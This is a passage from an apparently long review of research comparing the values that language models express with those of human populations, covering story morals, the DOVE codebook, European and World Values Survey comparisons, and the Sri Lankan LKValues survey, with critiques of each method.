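The team tried to narrow the gap by telling the models which values to reason with. They used a Dirichlet distribution to estimate how often people invoke each of the 60 values on a given topic, which let each topic differ moderately from the overall frequencies. For each answer, they drew a random value profile from that estimate and put it in the prompt, so one answer might stress loyalty and the next privacy.

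With these profiles, entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, and the share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The verdicts also improved, with the average error in the proportion of people who found the behaviour acceptable falling from 22 percentage points under the best earlier method to 8. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that information is lost when specific values are grouped into broad categories.

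So the models use a narrow range of values by default but can use rarer ones when asked. However, the profiles came from the same collection of human comments that the team used as the standard, which makes the test easier. The profiles also contain only values from the list, so they can't include filial piety.

### Morals that fit none of Schwartz's values

All of that evidence is in English. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared people and models in 14 languages. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into all 14 languages. Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, read each version and wrote the moral of the story, giving 588 morals by 588 people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote one moral per version, 392 in all, with instructions to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the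 country concerned.

GPT-4o wrote 14 morals for a Dutch detective story, and 12 of them used the word "justice." A Czech reader's moral was "Even an old hand can make a mistake," and a Korean reader's was "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy."

Wu and Piper measured how similar the morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Morals that two people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for Gemini's morals and 0.68 for GPT-4o's. However, morals by two people writing in the same language were only about 0.01 more similar than those by two people writing in different languages. The variety missing from the models' morals is therefore mostly between individuals, with very little between cultures, although three readers per version is a small sample for detecting cultural differences.

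The researchers then had GPT-4o mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral involved, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash do the same. (An appendix gives the first judge as o4-mini, another OpenAI model.)

| Judge | People's morals with none of the ten values | Models' morals with none of the ten values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The last figure can't be quite right, since 0.1% of 392 morals is about 0.4. The count is presumably zero or one.

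Both judges found values less often in people's morals than in models', but the difference was 33 percentage points with one judge and 5 with the other. GPT-4o found no value in 211 of the human morals and Gemini found none in 28, so they disagreed about whether at least 183 morals contained any value. The judges agreed on 85.3% of individual labels, but most labels are "no", and two judges assigning labels at these rates would agree on nearly 70% by chance.

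Even with GPT-4o as judge, the 35.9% would include morals that may not express a value, along with any that express a value outside Schwartz's ten. For example, one person's moral for a Korean story was "Fate always finds you," which is a claim about how the world works and may not contain a value to label. Somebody would have to read all 211 morals to separate the two kinds, so the percentage wouldn't mean that Schwartz's theory is missing a third of human values.

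The results for particular values depend on the judge too.

| Value | People (GPT-4o judging) | GPT-4o's / Gemini's morals (GPT-4o judging) | People (Gemini judging) | GPT-4o's / Gemini's morals (Gemini judging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 44.9% / 24.0% | 65.1% | 73.0% / 70.4% |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 33.2% / 26.5% | 29.3% | 41.3% / 38.8% |
| Achievement | 3.6% | 2.0% / 4.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% / 17.3% |
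| Tradition | 1.2% | 1.0% / 3.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% / 7.7% |
| Hedonism | 3.1% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 9.2% | 6.6% / 5.6% |
| Power | 2.7% | 1.5% / 1.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% / 3.1% |

Wu and Piper conclude that models overuse common values such as security and benevolence and underuse power, achievement and hedonism. The labels from both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, support the claim of underuse for power and hedonism. Neither set clearly supports it for achievement, which Gemini's labels show more often in the models' morals than in people's. The models seem to neglect tradition only by Gemini's labels, which identify it in 65 of the 588 human morals, compared with 7 by GPT-4o's.

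GPT-4o may also detect values more easily in its own wording. It labeled the morals it wrote with an average of 1.7 values each and those Gemini wrote with 1.2, whereas Gemini labeled the two sets with nearly the same number (2.9 and 2.8).

Some of the gap probably comes from the procedure. The researchers prompted the models to reflect values "important and widely accepted in your culture", which encourages them to state common values outright, while the people only had to write the story's central lesson. When a person wrote several sentences, the researchers kept only the first. They also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This was reasonable, since some participants probably did use AI, but it necessarily made the remaining morals less like the models'. Putting the discarded morals back did not change the similarity results, but this check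 did not cover the Schwartz labels.

In a separate survey with over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers from the same countries preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every type of comparison, including against morals from their own country. Among human morals, they slightly preferred local ones. Readers can evidently prefer a polished moral about a common value to a local one, so preference surveys are a poor way to detect that the range of values has narrowed.

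### A codebook learned from blogs and essays

Schwartz's ten headings limited what the story study could find. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) started without preset headings in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*. Their method, DOVE, learns its list of values from text and measures how far a model's writing is from people's. They gathered 15,213 human documents from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States on 824 topics, such as the role of money in people's lives and the qualities of a good partner.

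They built the list, which they call a codebook, from 9,110 of the human documents and 1,566 written by models:

1. GPT-5.2 reads a document, sums up the author's position in a sentence, and describes each value that the author endorses.
2. A program groups similar descriptions, and GPT-5.2 names each group. This gave about 1,300 codes at first, including both "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety".
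3. A smaller model receives only the topic and the codes for a document and tries to write the document afresh. The closer it gets to the original, the less the codes have lost.
4. The program splits codes that are very common but still give poor reconstructions, and merges rarely used codes into their nearest neighbours. Then it returns to step 3.

After four rounds, 213 codes remained. One of them, "Filial Devotion", replaced the two earlier filial codes, so this list at least has an entry for what children owe their parents.

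The merging in step 4, like a frequency cut-off, disadvantages small groups. Korean writers supplied 8.6% of the documents and Japanese writers 9.4%, compared with about a third each for Chinese and American writers.

To compare a model with a country, the program works out what share of each document's values belongs to each code and averages the shares over all the documents. It then calculates the least effort needed to turn one set of shares into the other, as if moving piles of sand. The cost of moving weight from code $i$ to code $j$ is

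$$D_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,(1 - o_{ij})$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the difference in meaning between the codes and $o_{ij}$ is how much they overlap in that country's human documents. The method can leave some weight unmatched in return for a penalty, which stops a few odd documents from dominating the result.

As an invented example, suppose filial devotion makes up 20% of the values in a country's texts and a model never expresses it. If the model has an extra 20% on family harmony instead, with a difference in meaning of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.5, the penalty for moving that weight is $0.2 \times 0.3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.03$. If the extra 20% is on personal freedom, with a difference of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.1, the penalty is $0.2 \times 0.7 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.126$, about four times as much. A smaller penalty for family harmony is sensible in an overall comparison, since it is closer to filial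 devotion, but it also lets a model score well without ever expressing a value, as long as it expresses similar ones.

### Every model came out closest to Korea

Lee and colleagues tested 12 fairly small open models, three from each country. All 12 were closest to the Korean texts, and nine were furthest from the American ones. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, scored 65.9 for Korea and 57.2 for the United States, where higher means closer.

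This result is surprising, but it may not reflect national values, because the sources differ by country. The American documents include personal blogs and answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The Korean sources include petitions as well as blogs, and the Chinese ones include a collection of essays. A model that writes a tidy essay on every topic may match one country's mix of sources better than another's. In one American document, a writer who seems quite young describes getting up at eleven, rereading *Chicken Soup for the Preteen Soul* and deciding to spend the afterlife at camp. Models asked to write about death are unlikely to produce anything similar, wherever their developers are based.

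Telling a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to write as a person from a particular country had uneven effects. Writing as a Chinese person raised its score for China from 46.5 to 56.0, but writing as an American slightly lowered its score for the United States, from 52.9 to 51.7. It matched the Korean texts more closely when writing as a Chinese person (61.6) than as a Korean person (58.4).

As with the story morals, the size of the scores depends on which model extracts the values from the texts. Qwen3-14B scores 58.6 for the United States with GPT-5.2 as the extractor, 24.9 with gpt-oss-120b and 12.0 with GPT-5 nano. The order changes much less, and all 12 models are closest to Korea with every extractor. The scores can show that one model is closer than another to a collection of texts, but a score of 58.6 means little by itself.

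The codebook seems to capture useful information. DOVE's scores correlate at 0.32 with how well models detect offensive language in the four countries, compared with 0.24 for the best of five existing tests and 0.05 for a version that compares documents without a codebook. These correlations are weak and cover only 12 models, and detecting offensive language is very different from sharing a population's values.

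### Who wrote the human texts

In all three studies, the people are online writers: Reddit commenters, Prolific workers, bloggers, and users of question-and-answer sites. Lee et al. and Russo et al. both acknowledge that their writers may not represent people who are less active online. The seventy-eight-year-old mother in the Toronto example is probably not among these writers, though her son or daughter might be.

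DOVE narrows the range further by requiring each topic to have at least one document from each of the four countries. This excludes any subject that only Koreans write about, for example, along with any value that comes up only in that subject. The requirement is a reasonable way to compare countries fairly, but it removes some of the material in which a missing value would be easiest to see.

Models also learn mostly from text that people have put online, so they probably reproduce these writers' values best. The gap could well be larger for people who write little or nothing online, and none of these studies could measure it.

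### Values the extractor has no name for

All three studies share a weakness with Anthropic's fixed list, which could not have recorded *izzat* as a distinct value. Kaleido was limited to GPT-4's vocabulary, and the judges of the story morals had only ten values to choose from. For DOVE, GPT-5.2 could describe values freely, but only those it recognised.

In an invented example, a man posts that he left his mother alone in hospital, and one comment reads only "Who raised you?" Many readers would take this as an appeal to what a son owes his mother. An extractor without that concept would probably miss it. The same extractor would have no trouble with a model's comment that the man "failed to consider his mother's emotional well-being", because the value is stated in standard vocabulary.

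An extractor's failure to recognize some values should affect human texts more than model texts, and it can make people look either less or more diverse than they are. Suppose the true list has five values (autonomy, honesty, loyalty, respect and filial piety) and the extractor can detect only the first four. In a model's texts, 70% of value mentions are of autonomy, 10% each are of honesty, loyalty and respect, and none are of filial piety.

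| How people spread their mentions | True gap in normalised entropy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each of the five values | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 60% on filial piety, 10% on each of the others | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Skipping the unnamed value understates the gap when it is one value among many, but overstates the gap when it is the value a community cares about most, because the minor values that remain are evenly spread and make the community look perfectly diverse. The measured gap is the same in both rows, although the model neglects a fifth of what the first community values and three fifths of what the second values.

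The Reddit data look more like the first row, because even the most common value accounts for only 5.5% of people's mentions. For this reason, the 0.11 difference in entropy is probably too small. But comments are full of slang and sarcasm, and an extractor that misreads them may spread labels across values nobody meant. That would raise people's entropy and have the opposite effect on the difference. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

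The bias affects the other two studies differently. A story moral whose value goes unnamed counts as fitting none of Schwartz's ten values, so people seem to express fewer values than they do. If DOVE misses a value that only people express, the values that remain are mainly those they share with models, which would usually make people and models look more alike than they are.

Lee and colleagues ran a check that could show whether GPT-5.2 misses more values in people's writing or in models' writing. Three annotators read 50 documents, marked the core values themselves, and only then looked at what GPT-5.2 had extracted. It had captured all the core values in 80% of cases. The documents were in Korean and English only, and the result combines 30 written by people with 20 written by models. If every failure was in a human text, GPT-5.2 missed at least one core value in a third of the human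 texts and none in the model texts. If the failures were spread evenly, the comparison between the two groups is much fairer. Reporting the two rates separately would show how the failures were distributed.

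## Model answers compared with population surveys

An extractor can miss a value it has no name for. A questionnaire avoids this problem because the question supplies the value. For several years, researchers have asked language models survey questions and measured how far the answers are from those of people in particular countries and groups.

These studies measure models' answers, so they bear on taxonomies only if a model with skewed answers also lists and weighs values in a skewed way. There is some evidence that the skew extends to how a model weighs values, but much less that it extends to which values the model lists. None of the studies below tested this directly.

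### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), from Ghent University, is the most detailed comparison. It uses 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one of the questions are portraits based on Schwartz's theory, and the others cover subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. The team asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question 20 times in English and took each model's most common answer.

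They then compared that answer with every respondent's. For one person, one model and one question, the score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{person} - a_{model}|}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of possible answers. If a person chooses 5 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 3, the score is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. Averaging over questions gives a score for each person, and averaging over people gives one for each group.

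| Grouping | Worst fit | Best fit | Gap in score | Gap in points on a five-point question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Bulgaria | Sweden | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Religion | Muslims | Protestants | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| How people feel about their household income | Least comfortable | Most comfortable | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Gender | Men | Women | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The fit was also poor for Eastern Orthodox Christians and for several Balkan and Baltic countries, but good for Scandinavia and central Europe. It improved with education and was especially good for people with doctorates. It was worse for unemployed people, religious people generally, and those who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. The gaps are small in absolute terms but follow much the same pattern across the ten models.

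The differences between countries hardly changed when the team reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. Bulgaria's poor fit therefore probably doesn't just reflect a population with less money and schooling than Sweden's. Country and personal characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people with the same recorded country and characteristics.

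Model answers fit both the respondents who spent the most time on the internet and those who spent the least better than average. This result goes against the idea that models mainly reproduce the values of people who write a lot online. However, 22.5% of respondents have no figure for time online, and they could well include people who never use the internet.

It is less clear how much of this concerns values, because some questions are about beliefs that Schwartz's definition of a value would exclude, such as whether most people try to be fair and whether humans cause climate change. When the team looked only at the 21 portraits, country explained much less of the variation for most models. The religious gap may also come from a few subjects. On the 11 of 47 questions about gay rights or gender equality, models usually either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Wightman and colleagues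 suspect that respondents with traditional views on these subjects account for much of the gap. Muslims' low scores therefore don't show that models disagree with them about charity or family, and none of the 47 questions is about looking after one's parents.

### Outside Europe

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models between November 2024 and April 2025 with 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey (WVS). It asked the questions in the main language of each of 11 countries on several continents, then correlated the models' answers with each country's average answers on 23 of the WVS questions. A correlation near 1 means that the models gave high and low answers to the same questions as people in that country did.

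For the first column of figures below, the researchers told the models to answer as "a human" in each of the 11 languages. For the other two columns, they told the models in English to answer as a person from the relevant country (for Egypt, as an Arab).

| Country | Fit when answering as "a human" | Fit with the country when answering as someone from it | Fit of those same answers with the United States |
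|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| India | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

When the models answered as an Indian person, their answers were much closer to those of Americans than to those of Indians. The instruction did shift some answers from country to country in roughly the right direction, such as those on the importance of religion and the acceptability of casual sex, but the models' overall profile stayed close to that of the same four countries. Also writing the questions in the local language brought no clear further improvement. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual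 large language models and cultural diversity*, similarly found that one model's civic and moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

Japan probably ranks near the top because Japanese respondents answered these 23 questions similarly to Germans, so a model that fits Germany will also fit Japan, rather than because models have learned Japanese values especially well. The result changes with a different questionnaire. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By default, most came closest to the United States. The models had trouble matching Japan and China even when told to, although two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

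*LLMs and Cultural Values* leaves the importance of family out of its correlations because the ratings were almost identical across countries and across models. Leaving it out makes sense statistically, but people in two countries can call family "very important" and still disagree about whether a daughter should turn down a job to live with her mother.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2023) found that the answers of five GPT models were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models represented Americans over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers worst. But *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) found that on a question about having gay neighbours, the answers of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest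 from those of people in the Netherlands.

### How narrow the range is

A model could lean towards one group of countries and still give varied answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* examines both things at once for 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents. Each model answered 150,000 queries spread over 625 scenarios. In the ten-value Schwartz space, each model or country becomes a cloud of points with an average position $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. The distance $W$ between clouds $A$ and $B$ is given by

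$$W^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B - 2\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term of the squared distance compares average positions, and the second compares spreads. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in average positions. The models' spreads were also narrow, and 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller spread than any country.

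People within a country differ much more than country averages do, so a model can be far from every average and still close to many individuals. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are unlike any human being. The closed models were mostly closest to a type of respondent who makes up about a tenth of the sample and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The spread in a country's answers also measures something different from the spread in a model's, because the first comes from thousands of people and the second from one system answering repeatedly.

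The Community Alignment survey, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, replaces the questionnaire with a choice between chatbot answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the answer they preferred from four options. For most requests, the team had prepared one answer at each end of a WVS axis and one balanced answer, and the fourth was a standard answer from the model Llama 3.3. As an example, Zhang and colleagues describe someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One answer expresses hope that the person's faith will bring them strength, and another says that healing takes time.

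The team then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to score each answer. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side of both axes. Only 41% of people fell within the models' range, even though the team defined it generously to include anyone at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

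Zhang and colleagues also report wide variation among people within each country, but some of this is probably chance. About 14 of a person's 20 requests concerned the two WVS axes, so each score rests on roughly seven choices if the axes had equal shares. Suppose somebody has no preference and picks at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of their score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/6}{7}} \approx 0.15$$

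Completely indifferent people's scores would therefore scatter around the middle, with some in every corner of the map. People's scores did centre on "balanced". This makes the 41% hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the finding that the models lean one way, since indifference wouldn't produce a lean.

### Answering as somebody else

The narrow range seems to be a default that instructions can change. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) described people by ten cultural traits, such as religiosity, national pride and what they think children should learn. They had the small open model gpt-oss-20B write a short profile for each of the 93,312 possible combinations, and a model then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the WVS map when it had no persona, but with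 the personas they covered a much larger area than the world's countries do.

The team also grouped the personas by continent, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and compared each group's answers to 36 questions with those of real people. The average score was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, but that is hard to judge without knowing what random answers would score. By a stricter standard, about 57% of the comparisons were close.

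On the revised moral foundations questionnaire, the personas differed clearly on loyalty, authority and purity but much less on care and equality. Human populations show a similar pattern. But the traits used to build the personas included religiosity and national pride, which are nearly the same things the purity and loyalty questions measure, so the model may only have been repeating its instructions.

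### Wording, repetition and the middle of the scale

Many critics doubt that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question reveals anything stable. Johnson gives examples from 2022 of Google's models giving different answers to nearly equivalent questions, such as how important or how unimportant religion or family is. Newer models are generally more consistent, though not all are. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the answers to account for this inconsistency, the overall scores shifted noticeably but the differences between groups remained.

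It can also be unclear whether a model is answering as an AI or as a human. When asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure. For this reason, *LLMs and Cultural Values* excludes all answers given without an instruction to reply as a human. Most earlier studies gave no such instruction. Translation can also make answers hard to compare across languages. In the official German version of the WVS, the question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while in the Arabic version it refers to sex outside marriage. To make such comparisons more reliable, Labat, Ollion and Yvon, in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, have released a set of European survey questions in eight languages, all translated by people.

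Models also refuse to answer some questions, usually the revealing ones. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight question versions that at least one model never answered, most of them controversial or about particular institutions. In the 11-country study, questions about national pride and abortion got the fewest usable answers.

A model can score well by choosing the middle of the scale. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that answers 3 gets an average score of 0.76, and one that answers 5 gets 0.60, although each matches one person's answer exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708) had the highest overall scores in the European study, and Wightman and colleagues singled out these two for answering at the midpoint. They also checked whether people's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers could explain the group differences, and concluded that it doesn't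 explain the main results but may contribute, especially for these two models.

The models may also have memorised the WVS, since its questions and results have been public for decades. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly to reduce this risk, though it has been running since 2002 and repeats many of its questions.

Some researchers instead ask models for advice, which makes it less obvious that the question is about values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this with three models, using scenarios based on WVS questions about family duty, deference to authority, divorce, gender roles and religion. This is one of the few designs covered here that could detect a model's position on what children owe their parents.

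### What a good average can hide

Even if a model's answers are stable, they can match the distribution of a population's answers to every question and still misrepresent how answers to different questions are related. Here are invented answers from 100 people and 100 runs of a model to the questions "Does religion matter to you?" and "Does duty to your parents matter to you?"

| | Both matter | Only religion | Only duty to parents | Neither |
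|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Model | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In both rows, 50 answers say that religion matters and 50 say that duty to parents does, so comparing one question at a time would show a perfect match. But people who hold one value nearly always hold the other (a correlation of 0.8), while the model's answers on the two are unrelated. This difference matters for taxonomies built by factor analysis, which relies on such correlations.

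The persona study by Greco and colleagues shows how this could happen. It included every combination of traits once, so a very religious persona is no more likely than any other to want children to be obedient. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations would be rare or implausible in real life, but the group averages still matched real people's answers fairly well. Matching individuals is much harder. *SocioBench* (2025), which uses more than 480,000 survey records from over 30 countries, reports that models predict a particular person's answers correctly only 30–40% of the time.

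Country averages can also hide minorities. If 80% of a country rates tradition 6 out of 6 and the other 20% rates it 1, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 matches the country's average exactly but is four points away from everyone in the minority. *LLMs and Cultural Values* relies on country averages and describes equating a culture with a country as a "gross simplification". Scoring the model against individuals, as in the European study, avoids the problem only if researchers also report the minority's score separately. They can do this only if the survey recorded who belongs to the group and included enough of its members.

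### From skewed answers to skewed lists

The Community Alignment result is the best evidence that a survey skew carries over to a taxonomy, because it comes from free-form answers to ordinary requests, the kind of text Huang and colleagues ran their extractor on. If most models' answers lean towards secular and self-expressive values, a list extracted from those answers will give traditional values little weight. GPT-4's neglect of religion and authority in DailyDilemmas suggests the same skew in lists that a model writes on request, but this evidence comes from only one old model.

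Survey answers are much weaker evidence of which values a model's taxonomy would leave out. A survey question names the value and asks how much it matters, so a model that gives obedience the lowest rating still shows that it can recognise obedience as a value.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues drew four ordinary answers from a model, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they told the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, although the instruction didn't mention tradition. The ValuePrism prompt is closer to this instruction, because it asked GPT-4 for all potentially relevant values, including opposing ones. The survey results therefore probably exaggerate the gaps in lists like ValuePrism's. They may be a better guide to lists made by asking only for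 the most important values, since a model limited to three or four values will tend to omit those it ranks low.

Testing whether models with more skewed answers also write more skewed lists might not reveal much, because nearly all the models in these studies lean the same way. A more informative test would have one model list the values in the same situations several times, first with no persona and then as a devout Orthodox Bulgarian, a secular Swede and so on. If the personas add values, the default list has gaps that the model could have filled. If they change only the order, the skew affects how much weight the model gives each value but not which values it lists. The test would miss any value that the model can't name under any persona.

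## Lists that start from local surveys and interviews

Asking people can reveal values that a model has no name for, which giving the model different personas can't do. A locally derived list takes its values from what members of one society say in their own terms. Few lists made for AI fully fit this description, because researchers usually choose the questions and models now often suggest some of the values.

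One of the best documented examples comes from Sri Lanka. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) used a survey to reduce 51 candidate values to 40, then built training data and a test around those 40.

### Where the 51 candidates came from

The team started with questions from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online test of political views. They kept questions that seemed to reveal a value and that made sense in Sri Lanka. Because they expected global surveys to under-represent what matters in a particular society, they also asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to search the internet for Sri Lankan values. After discussing the suggestions and removing any that the survey questions already covered, they had 15 more candidate values, which they tested with 15 scenario questions.

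The paper doesn't name the 15 values that the team thought the global surveys lacked, but exactly 15 of the 51 values have 192 or 193 answers on average, and these are probably the ones: accountability, compassion, contentment, culture and tradition, environmentalism, gratitude, hospitality, minimalism, modesty, multiculturalism, non-violence, patriotism, resilience, respect for elders and shamefulness (a sense of shame).

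If so, all 15 passed the survey, with an average endorsement of 84%. Only 25 of the other 36 passed, and their average was 63%. The chatbots may have been good at picking values that Sri Lankans hold, but the type of question could also explain the difference. Muthugala and colleagues noticed that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it directly but supported it in a scenario, and concluded that the term was unfamiliar. Scenarios may also make agreement easy, since few people will side against compassion in a concrete case.

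The team defends using chatbots on the grounds that people merged the suggestions and respondents could reject them, so none went onto the list automatically. That protects the list against bad suggestions, but rejecting suggestions can't add a value that neither the surveys nor the chatbots proposed.

### Forty values by majority

The survey was in Sinhala, Tamil and English and ran online for 30 days. The team hoped for 385 respondents and got 205. They kept every value that more than half of the respondents endorsed, which removed these eleven:

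| Dropped value | Endorsement |
|---|---|
| Anti-corruption | 7.9% |
| Democracy | 10.7% |
| Cooperation | 21.6% |
| Peace | 31.6% |
| Pride | 35.9% |
| Modernity | 37.2% |
| Humanity | 38.0% |
| Political freedom | 43.1% |
| Social standing | 44.5% |
| Wealth | 46.0% |
| Community | 46.9% |

Some of these results are hard to believe. Only 8% of respondents endorsed anti-corruption, but 92% endorsed accountability. Peace got 32% and non-violence 91%; humanity got 38% and compassion 89%. In each pair, the value that passed is one of the 15 that probably had a scenario question. Muthugala and colleagues warn that the low scores reflect how people responded to these particular questions and may not reflect how important the values are to them. That is a sensible reading, but it means the survey dropped some values for reasons that may have little to do with what Sri Lankans care about.

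Values near the cut are undecided anyway. The researchers used an 85% confidence level, at which the margin of error for a value that half of 205 people endorse is

$$1.44 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{205}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 points. Equality (52.5%) and justice (52.7%) passed by less than that, and community and wealth failed by less than that. At the more usual 95% level, the margin is 6.8 points, and belonging, spirituality and social standing become undecided too. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample and these respondents volunteered online.

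A larger sample would settle the close cases but wouldn't help minorities, because a majority rule removes their values by design. Of the 205 respondents, 162 were Sinhalese, and the other 43 included Tamils, Muslims and three Burghers (Sri Lankans of partly European descent). If a group makes up a share $g$ of the sample, and a value has the support of a share $r$ of that group and a share $q$ of everybody else, the value stays on the list only if

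$$g\,r + (1-g)\,q > 0.5$$

For the 43 non-Sinhalese respondents, $g$ is 0.21, so a value endorsed by all of them but by no Sinhalese respondents would score 21% and be dropped. To be kept, it would also need the support of 60 Sinhalese respondents. A value that none of the 43 endorsed could be kept with 103 Sinhalese endorsements.

Muthugala and colleagues wanted a threshold that would exclude "weakly supported or niche constructs" but still leave a broad list. They rejected a two-thirds rule because it could remove widely held values that vary between regions, religions or ethnic groups. That rule would have left 30 values and excluded authority, spirituality, equality and justice. They acknowledge that even a simple majority may exclude values that matter a great deal to a minority of people. Keeping any value that most members of at least one group endorse would avoid this, but the sample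 is so small that two Burghers could add a value by themselves.

In this survey, the ethnic groups agreed about most values, including respect for elders, family and hospitality. They differed most on spirituality. However, all the candidate values had already passed a test of general relevance to Sri Lanka, so they were unlikely to include a value specific to one minority.

### What the survey reveals about other lists

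In the Sri Lankan survey, 97.4% of respondents endorsed respect for elders, the highest share for any of the 51 values, and 93.1% endorsed family. Neither value has a counterpart among the 92 in the system that Ye and colleagues derived from language models. The sample is small and self-selected, but sampling bias is very unlikely to have produced 97% endorsement of a value that few Sri Lankans hold. The survey is good evidence that the model-derived system lacks values that many Sri Lankans hold.

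The comparison with Schwartz is less clear-cut. Honouring parents and elders is one of his conformity items, and modesty in his refined list resembles humility. The nineteen values in that list do not include hospitality, gratitude or resilience by name, though they may still cover the motives behind them. Hospitality and gratitude, for example, could loosely fit under benevolence.

A local list can show that a particular value is missing from a taxonomy, but it can't show what percentage of Sri Lankan values the taxonomy lacks, because that percentage depends on how finely the list divides them. LKValues, for example, has one entry for family. For a later step, the researchers wrote more specific keywords for each value, and those for family include filial piety, preserving the lineage, solidarity between siblings and the interdependence of the extended family. A taxonomy without any of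 these has one gap if we count entries and at least four if we count keywords. The candidate values were also limited to those that came up in surveys and chatbot responses, so they aren't a sample of everything that Sri Lankans value.

### From forty values to 150,000 examples

Much of the project's most specifically Sri Lankan content is in its keywords. The keywords under gratitude include repaying one's parents, those under spirituality include making merit, and those under cooperation include *attam*, the exchange of labour. The team took these from Sri Lankan cultural texts, news archives and policy documents. The survey tested only the broader headings, most of which could appear on a list from almost any country.

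Some of the values that the survey removed also came back at this stage. The published keyword list has 47 headings, not 40. Eight of the eleven dropped values have their own headings, and the other three are keywords under other headings. Anti-corruption, for example, is under accountability. One of the three sample questions from the finished test is labeled "peace". The paper says the survey determined the labels used throughout, but the majority vote seems to have had less effect than that.

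The training data came from English-language Sri Lankan news. GPT-5-mini processed about 73,000 articles, assigned a value to 46,717 of them, and turned these into about 150,000 short examples, each with a situation, a value and an explanation of how the situation supports the value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala version. Three Sri Lankan annotators agreed closely when they labelled 100 of the articles, but nobody checked how well the news covers the 40 values. News is mostly about public affairs, so it may contain little about how people treat their grandparents.

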